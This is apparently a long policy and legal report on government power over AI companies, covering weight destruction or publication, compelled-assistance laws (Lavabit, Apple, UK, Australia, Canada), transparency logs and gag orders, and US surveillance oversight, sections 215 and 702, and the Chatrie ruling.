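A company facing seizure could try to make its model weights unrecoverable. If it has encrypted every stored copy, destroying the key would do this in seconds. If the key is split so that any two of three shares can reconstruct it, two holders could do the same by deleting their shares, even if the company objected. Someone would also have to cut the power to the running machines to clear the weights from memory.

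Destroying model weights to keep them from the government could send people to prison in the United States. Under federal law, destroying records or physical objects to obstruct a federal investigation or an agency's work carries a sentence of up to 20 years. In 2015 the Supreme Court interpreted physical objects here to mean those that record or preserve information, which would likely include a disk of model weights. A separate offence, with a maximum of five years, covers destroying property to prevent an authorised seizure.

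Deleting early is also risky, because the 20-year offence includes destruction in contemplation of an investigation. Deleting old models on a fixed schedule, for ordinary business reasons, carries much less risk but doesn't help with the model the company is selling. A foreign holder who deleted a share might be beyond the reach of US prosecutors, but an executive in California who asked for the deletion would not.

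These laws protect lawful seizures, so destroying the key may be justified if armed men arrive without authority. But the staff would have to judge the men's authority within minutes and could not undo a mistake. The company would lose a model that may have cost billions to train, and its customers would lose the service. Anthropic also cannot shut down the Claude models already running on classified networks, so destroying its own copies during the Pentagon dispute would have cut off civilian users and left the military with a working model.

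Destroying the weights makes the most sense when a government is seizing power unlawfully, has no copy of its own and cannot get a comparable model from a rival company.

### Publishing the weights

A company could instead publish the weights, so a government that seized them would get only what everyone already has. RAND points out that securing particular copies is then pointless. The nurse's union could run the model on its own servers, and an order to the developer could not switch it off the way the Commerce Department's order switched off Claude Fable 5.

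Publishing a model's weights ends a state's monopoly on the model, but that state and every other can still use it. A government can also run its copy on a far larger scale than most others could, because a 2-terabyte model needs a room of expensive machines and a ministry can afford many such rooms. Publishing reduces the risk that worries Forethought, that a small group will keep the strongest capabilities to itself, but increases the risk from everyone else.

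How much the risk grows depends on what the model can do. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that about 50 partners testing Anthropic's Mythos found more than 10,000 serious software flaws with it, and that it wrote working attacks by itself. Had Anthropic published those weights, criminals could have started looking for the same flaws before anyone fixed them. Training the model to refuse would not have stopped them, because they could have removed those refusals with further training.

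A company cannot reverse a decision to publish its model's weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that could produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate.

The case for publishing weights is stronger for less capable models, and companies already publish them for commercial reasons. Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek released new open-weight models in April 2026. Someone who wants a private assistant beyond any government's control can use one of these today. Open-weight models also limit what a government gains by seizing a closed model, because it gains only that model's advantage over the best one anyone can download.

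## Can a government order a company to remove its own protections?

A company that cannot read its users' chats, or cannot decrypt its own stored weights without outside help, still writes the software that imposes those limits. If a warrant for the nurse's conversation produces nothing, a government may order the company to change its system so that it can provide data in response to the next warrant.

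Lawyers distinguish between ordering a company to hand over something it has and ordering it to build something new. Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 makes this distinction clearly. The head of a police or intelligence agency can issue a technical assistance notice, which requires a company to give help it can already provide. Only the Attorney-General, with the communications minister's approval, can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to build a new way of helping. Elsewhere the boundary is less clear, and companies have often had to go to court to establish it.

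### Lavabit's five keys

In June 2013 the US government got a court order to attach a device to the network of Lavabit, an e-mail service. The device would record whom one customer wrote to and when. Prosecutors later accidentally revealed, in a badly redacted court file, that the customer was Edward Snowden.

Lavabit encrypted its traffic, so the device was useless without Lavabit's keys. According to the appeal court's opinion, quoted by the law blog cyb3rcrim3 (2014), Lavabit had only five pairs of keys, one for each mail protocol, and more than 400,000 customers shared them. The government therefore could not ask for Snowden's key alone. It obtained a warrant for everything necessary to decrypt one account's messages, "including encryption keys" (quoted in Just Security). Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, offered to collect the data on that account himself, but prosecutors did not want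 to depend on him. He then supplied the keys as 11 pages of tiny print. The court fined him $5,000 a day until he provided a usable copy. He did so two days later and then closed the service.

Lavabit lost its appeal in April 2014. According to Homan and Kincaid (2013), the judges in *United States v. Lavabit* upheld the contempt finding because the company's single-sentence objection in the lower court had not preserved its argument. The court did not decide whether the government may demand a key that exposes every customer in order to monitor one.

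Lavabit already had the keys, so it did not have to build anything. The short-lived keys described earlier would have protected recorded traffic, but agents could still have impersonated Lavabit's server to customers who connected later.

### Apple and the San Bernardino phone

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered an iPhone that one of the attackers had used for work. Apple could read the phone's online backups and gave them to the FBI. The last backup dated from about six weeks before the attack, so investigators wanted to unlock the phone.

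The phone imposed delays after wrong passcodes and could erase its data after ten of them. Without those limits, a computer could try a code about every 80 milliseconds and test all 10,000 four-digit codes in 13 minutes. An iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed, so the FBI could not install its own version. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write and sign a version that lacked the limits and would run only on this phone.

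Apple estimated that writing the software would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks, and it asked the court to cancel the order. It argued that other police forces would demand the same software for other phones. According to Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025), the FBI got into the phone by other means, so the court never fully resolved the question.

The judge had relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions, such as search warrants. In 1977 the Supreme Court allowed a judge to use it to make a telephone company help record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy a burden the order placed on it and whether investigators could manage without its help. A judge cannot use the Act to impose a duty that Congress has decided against.

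Two weeks after the San Bernardino order, a judge in a Brooklyn drug case refused to make Apple unlock another iPhone, partly because of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). This 1994 law requires telephone companies to build wiretapping into their networks but exempts information services. Neither ruling binds other courts, so it is still unsettled whether a US judge can make a technology company write software to defeat its own security.

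### Apple's keys in China

China used a general law, rather than an order in a particular case, to get Apple to change who could reach its encryption keys. A cybersecurity law that took effect in 2017 requires companies to store certain data in China. In 2018 Apple transferred mainland users' iCloud accounts to a state-backed company in Guizhou province and moved those accounts' encryption keys to China.

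Apple said it still controlled the keys and had built no backdoor. The encryption had not changed. But a Chinese agency that wanted a user's photos had previously needed help from the US legal system, and could now use Chinese law against people and buildings in China. There was no public court case, so the terms of any demand for keys since then are unknown. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the Guizhou company still runs the service. Apple's support pages do not make clear whether the service's users can turn on its strongest iCloud protection.

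### The UK order to Apple

Apple's Advanced Data Protection (ADP) is an optional setting that keeps the encryption keys to a user's backups, photos and notes only on the user's own devices. Without it, Apple holds the keys and can decrypt the data.

In January 2025 the UK Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice. According to Computer Weekly, a later court filing, based on assumed facts, described the notice as covering all data stored on iCloud by users worldwide. After the Washington Post revealed the notice in February, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection (ADP) to new users in the UK. In March it challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about government surveillance.

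In April the tribunal refused the government's request to keep even the claimant's identity secret. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the government had issued a new notice in September, which appeared to cover only British users. The tribunal later dismissed Apple's claim because of "a change of circumstances", and Apple filed another in July 2026.

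On November 19, 2026, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) ruled on whether the government had to admit that the notice requiring access to Apple data existed. The government argued that confirming it would damage national security. The judges disagreed, partly because they inferred that ministers had authorised the briefings behind press reports about the notice. They confirmed the notice with the words "as is the case", quoted in The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*.

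The notice is still in place, and its contents are still secret. The parties expect a hearing in the first half of 2027 on whether it is lawful. Apple will argue that the government cannot use these powers to regulate the security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with privacy more than its aim requires. The government says it requires Apple only to "maintain the ability" to help investigators, and that such decisions do not belong "in the boardrooms of technology companies". New UK users still cannot turn on ADP. Existing users will have to turn it off, but Apple had set no deadline as of the day of the ruling.

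### Which laws allow an order to build?

| Law | Who decides | Can it require a new capability? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US All Writs Act (1789) | A federal judge, in support of a case or warrant | Unsettled | No unreasonable burden; no duty that Congress has decided against |
| US CALEA (1994) | Congress, in the law itself | Yes, from telephone and similar carriers | Exempts information services |
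| UK Investigatory Powers Act (2016) | Home Secretary, with a judicial commissioner's approval | Yes | Must be necessary and proportionate |
| Australian Assistance and Access Act (2018) | Attorney-General, with another minister's approval | Yes | No "systemic weakness" |
| Canadian Bill C-22 (not yet law) | Cabinet, or the public safety minister | Yes | No "systemic vulnerability" |

The United Kingdom has the most direct power to order a company to remove its own protections. Section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets the government impose obligations relating to "the removal by a relevant operator of electronic protection" that the operator applied, and a notice imposing them can require action outside the UK. Parliament amended the Act in 2024 to stop a company from reducing its ability to assist the authorities while a notice is under review.

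In Australia, a government notice cannot require a company to introduce a weakness that affects a whole class of technology, or stop it from fixing one. But this ban does not cover a weakness introduced only on a particular target's devices or accounts, provided it does not endanger other people's data. Australian law could therefore allow a notice that requires a special version of an app for one suspect.

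Canada's Bill C-22 is close to becoming law. According to Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt (2026) in *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III*, it would let the minister order any electronic service provider to build ways for officials to get information. They read "electronic service provider" broadly enough to include an AI company. A provider would not have to comply if doing so created a systemic vulnerability. The government says the bill does not compel backdoors.

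The Senate passed the bill on December 3, 2026, by 58 votes to 6, and returned it to the House of Commons with amendments. According to Geist's *I Obviously Believe It Can* (2026), senators rejected a proposal to bar the government from using this part of the bill to make providers decrypt data or weaken end-to-end encryption. Tony Dean, who opposed the proposal, said it would erode police powers and was also unnecessary because the bill did not affect end-to-end encryption. When a colleague asked how both could be true, Dean replied, "I obviously believe it can." The government also opposes an amendment that would require every obligation to be necessary and proportionate.

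Bill C-22's decryption clause copies CALEA, under which a carrier must decrypt a message only if it supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it. Geist points out that the bill extends this rule to messaging services, which Congress exempted. The clause would protect Signal, which does not have its users' keys, but it would do little for the nurse, because an ordinary chatbot company supplies the encryption between her phone and its server and can decrypt what she sends. With confidential inference, the key exists only inside the TEE, and a court would have to decide whether the company has the means to decrypt.

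The EU came close to adopting a similar power. Mondaq's *Chat Control* traces a 2022 proposal to let authorities order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to scan for child sexual abuse material. In October 2025 Denmark, which was chairing the negotiations, conceded that no compromise was in sight and proposed dropping the mandatory orders. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 307 to 306 against extending a temporary scheme for voluntary scanning. The scheme lapsed in April, and the member states' governments moved to revive it in July.

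### Three orders an AI company might get

#### Start logging

In 2016, Apple told the court that the software the FBI wanted would take weeks to write. A company with zero data retention may not be able to make that argument, because recording a user's future prompts may take only a few lines of code or a changed setting.

US wiretap law already lets a judge order a provider to help intercept messages, under stricter conditions than for a search warrant. But in 2003, a federal appeals court ruled that a company did not have to help the FBI listen to people in a car through the car's emergency-call system, because the eavesdropping stopped the emergency service from working. Copying the prompts sent to a chatbot would not interrupt the service, so that ruling would not help an AI company much. Zero data retention therefore probably would not protect a user's future conversations against a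 court order, though it does protect past ones.

#### Make a secret version for one user

If the company uses confidential inference, it can't start logging her prompts without changing the software inside the TEE. Her phone sends a question only to software whose fingerprint appears in a public transparency log. That leaves the company, or the agents giving it orders, with four main options:

- **Run an unlisted version.** Her phone sends it nothing.
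- **List the spying version.** Her phone accepts it, but everyone can see that a new version exists.
- **Show her a false log.** Her phone could receive a copy of the log with one extra entry. The log's final hash would then differ from the one other people have, which anyone who compared the two would notice. To make the comparison automatic, phones can demand that several independent witnesses sign each final hash.
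- **Change her phone.** An altered app could skip the check altogether.

The last option looks the most practical for a government. Apple writes the iPhone's system software and can sign a version for a single device, which is what the FBI asked for in 2016. People who use a chatbot in a browser are even more exposed, because the company's server sends them the page, including any checking code, each time they visit. A public log of app and web page versions would help, as long as something outside the company's control checks it. For example, Meta offers a browser extension that compares the code of WhatsApp's web page with a hash held by Cloudflare.

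The log also changes the legal argument. If a company cannot alter the service for one person without altering it for everyone, an order targeting the nurse would affect all its users. In Australia or Canada, the company could argue that this creates a systemic weakness.

#### Weaken the safety training

The British, Australian and Canadian powers exist to help investigators get information, so they do not fit an order to retrain a model. The All Writs Act fits only if the retraining is needed for a case before a judge. Otherwise, the US government would have to use something like the Defense Production Act, as the Pentagon threatened to do with Anthropic.

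An article on Mondaq, a site for lawyers' commentary, objects to orders to remove a model's protections on the grounds that its trained values may count as expression under the First Amendment. The article also calls a model without its safety training "a fundamentally different system", which is too strong, since retraining can remove refusals and leave most other abilities intact.

Outsiders could probably detect weaker safety training in a public model by sending it requests that the old version refused, but they could not test a version that ran only on classified machines.

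### Can a gag order silence a transparency log?

All these powers can come with secrecy requirements. In the UK, recipients of a notice may not disclose it without permission. In Australia, disclosing a notice can carry up to five years in prison. US judges can forbid a company to tell a user about a warrant. Under Canada's Bill C-22, providers generally could not disclose orders to facilitate access, according to Western Standard's *Justice Centre warns Bill C-22 threatens Canadians’ online privacy*.

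A gag order can stop a company from explaining a log entry, but phones still won't trust software that is missing from the log. If the company logs the spying version, a researcher in another country can notice it, ask what it does and publish the answer without breaking any order. If the government forbids the entry itself as a disclosure, the service cannot use the new software.

To get around this, officials would need the log's operator to help falsify it. For WhatsApp, the operator is Cloudflare, an American company that the US government could order to cooperate and keep quiet. Officials would find it harder to silence witnesses in several other countries.

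It is unclear whether a US court could compel a company to publish a false entry. Courts have allowed the government to impose silence, but forcing someone to publish a lie intrudes more on speech. The same question arises with a warrant canary, a statement that a company has received no secret orders, which it publishes regularly until it receives one. No court has decided whether the government can force a company to keep publishing a canary that has become false.

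The log is weakest against a change that looks like an accident. A government could order a company to put a subtle flaw, such as a predictable random number generator, into the version that everyone uses. That version would appear in the log like any other, but researchers might take years to find the flaw, particularly if they could not rebuild the software from its source code. A forged certificate from the chip maker, described in an earlier section, would make a new version unnecessary.

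Apple's case shows that a secret order can also become public without a log. The press learned of the first UK notice within weeks, and users could see that ADP had disappeared from British phones. The gag still restricted what Apple could tell the US government. US Congress members Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but had forbidden it to discuss the matter with Congress.

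### Lu's constitutional argument

An American company could argue that an order to build a backdoor violates the US Constitution. Lu makes this argument in a Harvard Journal of Law & Technology note about compute monitoring, under which cloud companies would report customers who train powerful AI models. A rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 covered foreigners' models that might help with malicious hacking, but did not explain how a cloud company should identify such models. If the customer had encrypted the work or run it in a TEE, the company might have to build a way to decrypt it.

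Lu relies partly on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government or its agents. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files for known abuse images. The law required Google to report such images but not to look for them. Lu reasons that a cloud company would become an agent if a law made it search data it would otherwise leave alone. She compares encryption to locking a briefcase, which gives the customer a reasonable expectation of privacy in the contents. Records of how much computing the customer bought would not have this protection.

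Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create an expectation of privacy because it resembles writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not historically protected. Lu replies that people can learn a language or guess a simple code, but cannot work out a key from general knowledge. Even if Lu is right, police can usually satisfy the Fourth Amendment by getting a warrant, so Lu's argument is much stronger against monitoring all customers than against an order about one suspect.

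Lu's other argument is that making a company write decryption software is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Some courts have treated encryption code as speech when people publish it to share ideas. Cloud companies publicly promise privacy, and Lu thinks building a backdoor would force them to contradict that promise. A court that agreed would uphold the order only if it were narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Lu expects a backdoor into every account to fail that test, because few accounts are relevant to the government and people with something to hide could add their own encryption.

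The best reply, which Lu attributes to Mark Bennett and Kyle Langvardt, is that purely functional code isn't speech. A backdoor gives instructions to a machine, and customers never read it. If every order to write software compelled speech, a carmaker could raise the same objection to writing software for a mandatory safety feature. This argument seems persuasive when the company can tell the public what it had to build, but it is weaker when a gag order keeps the company silent while customers rely on its old promises.

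In 2016, the government told the court that it wanted access to only one phone, and Lu accepts that such an order is easier to defend than a general backdoor. A company whose design cannot single out one user could argue that an order against it would amount to a general backdoor. Lavabit was in a similar position because its customers shared keys, but the trial court still ordered it to hand over the keys.

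### Comply, sue, withdraw or leave

Apple complied in China, where refusing might have meant giving up iCloud in one of its largest markets.

A company that challenges an order in court needs to raise every objection early, as Lavabit learned, and may have to wait for a hearing. Apple's hearing on the UK notice will come about two years after the first notice, and new British users cannot use ADP in the meantime.

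Withdrawing a feature avoids building a backdoor, but it can still give the government much of what it wanted. When British users lose ADP, Apple holds the keys to their backups and can decrypt them under a valid warrant. The first notice reportedly covered users worldwide, so withdrawal in Britain alone would not have satisfied it. An AI company that turned off confidential inference in one country and moved its users to ordinary servers would expose their new conversations to warrants in the same way. Closing the service there would protect those users better, though people like the nurse might turn to a competitor that keeps logs.

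Signal has told both houses of Canada's Parliament that it would leave the country rather than compromise its service. Gulf News' *Canada defends data bill amid fears of cybersecurity vulnerabilities* reports that Meta may withdraw some services if the bill passes unchanged. Such threats put pressure on the government because Canada would lose the services while the companies would keep most of their users.

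A company can't easily make the same threat to its home government. Levison could close Lavabit because it was a small business, but he had already given up the keys by then. A large AI developer would have to move staff, data centres and weights abroad, and the US government could use export controls to stop the weights from leaving.

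## How well do laws and oversight bodies restrain the government they bind?

Officials who order a company to weaken its own system are using a legal power, and other officials are responsible for checking how they use it. In the United States, these are judges, members of Congress, inspectors general and a small privacy board. They can impose limits that encryption cannot, such as forbidding an agency to search data it already has. But the government they watch appoints most of them, pays them and often decides what they get to see.

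### The overseers in late 2026

| Overseer | Job | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who issue warrants | Require probable cause before a search | Working, with authority over more kinds of data since June 2026 |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Approves surveillance for intelligence purposes, in secret | Working, but its March ruling against the government was still unpublished in late October |
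| Intelligence and judiciary committees of Congress | Question agencies, see classified material, write the laws | Working; Democrats take control in January 2027 |
| Inspectors general | Investigate their own departments from inside | President Trump fired about 17 in January 2025 |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Reviews counter-terrorism programmes for harm to privacy | One member out of five |

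The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consists of 11 federal judges chosen by the Chief Justice, and it usually hears only the government's side. To wiretap a suspected spy in the United States, the FBI needs approval from one of these judges for that particular case. For surveillance of foreigners abroad, the court approves only the general rules, normally once a year.

Congress can summon agency heads, cut agency budgets and write expiry dates into surveillance laws, so that agencies have to ask for renewal. Its members see classified material on condition that they keep it secret.

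Inspectors general can demand documents that their colleagues would not show a journalist. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general. In January 2025, Trump fired inspectors general without giving that notice. That September, a federal judge found the firings unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, because Trump could have given notice and fired them again.

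The privacy board has been weakened the most. Congress created it in 2004 inside the president's own office. After Bush administration officials heavily edited its first report, a member resigned, and in 2007 Congress made the board an independent agency, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). By the time of that article, the board had shrunk to one voting member. It later regained members, but in January 2025 Trump removed its three Democrats. One Republican, Beth Williams, remains, and the board needs three members to conduct official oversight business.

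Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A judge ordered their reinstatement in May 2025, but an appeals panel suspended the order, and in July the full court declined to reconsider, MLex reported. The appeal then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, which in June 2026 gave the president power to remove the leaders of independent agencies. A separate ruling protected governors of the Federal Reserve. Within days Trump had removed two members of the Election Assistance Commission and a third had resigned, and a White House official cited *Slaughter* as the authority, according to NHPR's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026). The privacy board case was argued on November 17. The Democrats' lawyer relied on the 2007 changes, according to Mathur-Ashton's *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing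 By Trump* (2026), an argument that looks hard to win after *Slaughter*.

The board still publishes under its own name, including an April 2026 staff report that largely praised a surveillance law then awaiting renewal and raised concerns that the FBI might be searching Americans' data too little. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes a critic who called it a "BethCLOB report". Without a quorum, the board cannot issue its own findings on facial recognition at airports, which it had studied for years, according to Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*. So a president disabled this check in a few days without repealing anything. Although the vacancies were public, outsiders can't tell which abuses a full board would have found.

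### Section 215 and the phone records

Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act let the FBI ask the surveillance court for business records "relevant" to an authorised terrorism investigation. Most readers took this to mean a suspect's records, such as a hotel bill or a car rental. In May 2006 the government secretly persuaded the court that every American's phone records were relevant, arguing that analysts could find unknown plotters only by searching the complete set. The National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting phone records since October 2001 on the president's authority alone.

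The NSA received the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. An analyst who suspected one number could look at everyone it had called, everyone those people had called, and then one step further. If each person has 75 contacts and none overlap, that search reaches 75 + 75² + 75³ people, or about 427,000.

The court and Congress both knew of the programme, and neither stopped it. Judges renewed the order more than 30 times in seven years, but none wrote a full opinion justifying it under section 215 until August 2013, after the programme had become public. The committees were briefed, but in 2011 the House intelligence committee did not pass the government's explanatory paper on to other members before the House voted to renew the law, so many of them voted without knowing what they were renewing. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew, could say only that when Americans learned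 how officials had interpreted the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry".

USA Today had described a phone-records database in 2006, but the government did not confirm it. Proof came in June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leak produced an actual court order to the phone company Verizon. The checks then worked fairly quickly:

- In January 2014 the privacy board concluded, by three votes to two, that section 215 did not authorise the programme. It found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation.
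- In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that "relevant" could not mean everything.
- In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the phone companies and made the NSA ask for those linked to a particular person or number. It also let the surveillance court hear outside lawyers and required the government to publish its important rulings.

Bulk collection stopped that November. The program that replaced it had narrower rules, but in 2018 the NSA still received 434 million call records, including duplicates, from orders covering 11 targets. The agency shut the program down the next year after technical problems, and section 215 expired in March 2020.

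Secret approval lasted seven years, and the collection continued for about two and a half more after the public learned of it. Judges, committees and agency lawyers had largely done what the system expected of them, but no opponent had the right to see the legal argument. The board that judged the programme unlawful in 2014 could not issue such a finding today.

### Who has to help under section 702

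Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies compel American companies to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each target. There are nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The agencies also keep messages between those targets and Americans.

In 2024 Congress widened the list of companies that an agency can order to help with surveillance. The surveillance court had ruled in 2022 that an unnamed company, reportedly a data centre, fell outside the law, and its appeal court agreed. Congress then added any service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications, but exempted hotels, homes, restaurants and community facilities. The Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for the kind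 of company in the court case, but a later attorney general can drop that promise without telling anyone. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, promised to narrow the text, but Congress did not enact his fix that year.

The older list probably covered AI companies already, because it includes firms that sell computer storage or processing to the public, and a chatbot service does both. The 2024 wording matters more for the operator of the data centre that houses the company's servers. An agency could now serve its order on the operator, which would have to provide the help needed and keep the order secret, so the AI company might never hear of it. If the company encrypts its disks, the operator can hand over only scrambled data. If the servers use trusted execution environments, the operator could let agents get close enough to attach the equipment described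 earlier, though no court has publicly ruled on whether it would have to. The law covers communications and would not authorise anyone to copy a model's weights.

A nurse in Ohio cannot lawfully be a target. Collecting a foreign target's chatbot conversations would also pick up fewer Americans than collecting the target's e-mail does, because each conversation has only one human participant. But a nurse in Canada could be a target if an agency expected foreign intelligence from her, and most people who use American chatbots live outside the United States. For them, the main limit on this power is the agency's own view of what counts as foreign intelligence.

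### Searching for Americans

Once the government has the data, the argument is over who may search it. The FBI has admitted to improper searches for people involved in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, and for people arrested at the racial justice protests of 2020. According to a coalition letter quoted in Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*, the FBI also ran improper searches for members of Congress, journalists, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

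In 2024 Congress rejected a warrant requirement but tightened the rules on sign-off, written reasons and record-keeping. FBI searches for information about Americans fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Statutory limits surely account for some of the overall decline.

These numbers are incomplete, however. On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court objected to software filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without following the 2024 rules. If an analyst searches for a foreign target, gets 2,000 messages, and filters them to show only those involving one woman in Ohio, the result is the same as searching for her. The court found that such filtering amounted to a search. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, argues that searches made this way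 were left out of both the audits and the annual count.

The court ordered the government to rebuild the filters but authorised another year of collection. Eight days later, an official fact sheet put the FBI's compliance at 98.9 per cent and did not mention the court's findings. The law required the government to publish the ruling or a summary by September 13. It had not done so by October 27, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Wyden, one of the senators who complained, had warned colleagues about the ruling in April but again could not describe it. The Justice Department's inspector general, whose office survived the firings, had put compliance at 98.6 per cent for the year to April 2025. He would not conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past", and he noted that the bureau was merging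 its understaffed auditing office into another division.

### A law that expired and kept working

The 2024 version of section 702 was due to expire in April 2026, but Congress extended it for ten days and then for 45. The House passed a three-year renewal with criminal penalties for deliberate misuse, but attached an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency, and on June 5 the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up. Democrats refused to support another short extension while Bill Pulte was acting Director of National Intelligence. The House rejected one by 198 votes to 218 on June 11, and the law lapsed the next day.

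Collection under Section 702 did not stop, because the court's approval in March runs for a year even if the statute expires. Jay Clayton, the new Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that its volume had not fallen substantially, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* He still wanted a renewal soon, in case companies refused to comply. Some telephone carriers had indicated in the spring that they might stop taking part if the law expired, because they could face lawsuits.

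Warner thinks a renewal can pass this year only as part of a larger bill, which would spare members a separate vote on warrants. The next real deadline is March 17, 2027. An expiry date is Congress's best tool for getting information out of an agency, and this one has led to months of argument and a serious chance of a warrant rule, although it took effect nine months late.

### From bank slips to phone locations

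A warrant protects people only where the law requires one. In 1976 the Supreme Court let investigators obtain a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips without a warrant, because he had voluntarily shown them to the bank. Three years later it applied the same reasoning, known as the third-party doctrine, to the numbers a person dials. Taken literally, the doctrine would let police read the nurse's e-mail and chats without a warrant unless a statute forbade it.

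*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made the first large exception, for phone companies' records of which masts a phone had connected to. The Court reasoned that a week of these records gives an intimate picture of a person's life. It also doubted that people really choose to share them, since a phone creates them just by being switched on. It left open whether police needed a warrant for less than a week of records.

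The next case began with a robbery at a Virginia credit union in May 2019. Police got a geofence warrant, which covers data on every phone near a place at a certain time. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. Google gave police anonymous data on 19 devices inside a circle with a 150-metre radius, then two hours of movements for nine of them, then three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

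In *Chatrie v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on June 29, 2026, that obtaining Chatrie's Location History data was a search under the Fourth Amendment. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that even two hours of data can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. The government argued that users had to switch Location History on, but Kagan replied that nearly everything on a smartphone requires some such step and that people do not give up their privacy by using their phones in ordinary ways. Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the data as Chatrie's own property. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

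The case also shows how slowly courts work. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020, but the ruling came only in 2026. The trial judge had found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith. Chatrie may therefore remain convicted even if he wins the Fourth Amendment argument. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that the officers first asked for further data on all 19 devices and settled for nine only because Google insisted.

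Google had moved Location History onto users' phones in July 2025, and it told the Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. The ruling still allows a geofence search if the warrant is good enough. Google's change prevents such a search regardless of the warrant, but only at Google.

### Does *Chatrie* protect chat logs?

As of May 2026, when the Congressional Research Service published *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, no federal court had decided whether users keep a constitutional expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. The *Chatrie* ruling makes it more likely that courts will find they do. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) derive a two-part test from the ruling, based on how sensitive the data is and whether the user shared it because they wanted the company to see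 or use it.

Chats easily pass the first part, because a year of someone's questions about illness, marriage and money reveals more about them than a list of phone masts. Prosecutors have an argument on the second part. Nobody needs Google to read their location diary, but the nurse sends her question so that the company's computers will process it, and a court could say that she wanted a third party to use it. The better answer is that she wanted a reply from a machine, much as e-mail users want the service to sort and deliver their mail. Kagan listed e-mails and documents among the things users reasonably regard as their own.

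Some courts may keep applying the old doctrine. In 2025 Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary Google searches, and Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, cites the ruling as a sign of how aggressively some judges still apply that doctrine. Rakoff's ruling against Heppner also treated chats as not confidential. *Chatrie* does not overturn it, because the ruling concerned legal privilege, which requires more than Fourth Amendment protection does.

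For American users the immediate change is small, because the Stored Communications Act and the companies' own policies already require a warrant for the content of chats. But the protection is more durable, because Congress can repeal a statute but not a constitutional ruling. Names and payment records still seem to resemble bank deposit slips, which the Fourth Amendment does not protect, and foreigners abroad generally have no Fourth Amendment rights.

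The main gap in the law concerns reverse searches, which start with a piece of data and look for the people connected to it. In September 2025, federal agents investigating child exploitation knew a suspect only by an online username, but he had told an undercover investigator about some of his ChatGPT prompts. In one, he had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. The agents got a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify whoever had typed it. That prompt was unusual enough to point to one person, but a warrant for everyone who had asked about going on strike at a particular hospital would cover a nurse and any colleagues who had asked. *Chatrie* did not settle what such a warrant requires. A company that cannot read its users' prompts could not carry out the search.

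### Data the government buys

An agency that cannot get a warrant can sometimes buy records that data brokers have collected from apps and websites. Laperruque and Ringrose argue that *Chatrie* should close this loophole, since it makes little sense for the Constitution's protection of location data to end when somebody buys it. But the Court did not rule on purchases. Immigration and Customs Enforcement argues that its purchases raise no constitutional problem because the records carry advertising identifiers instead of phone numbers, although buyers can often work out whose phone an identifier belongs to.

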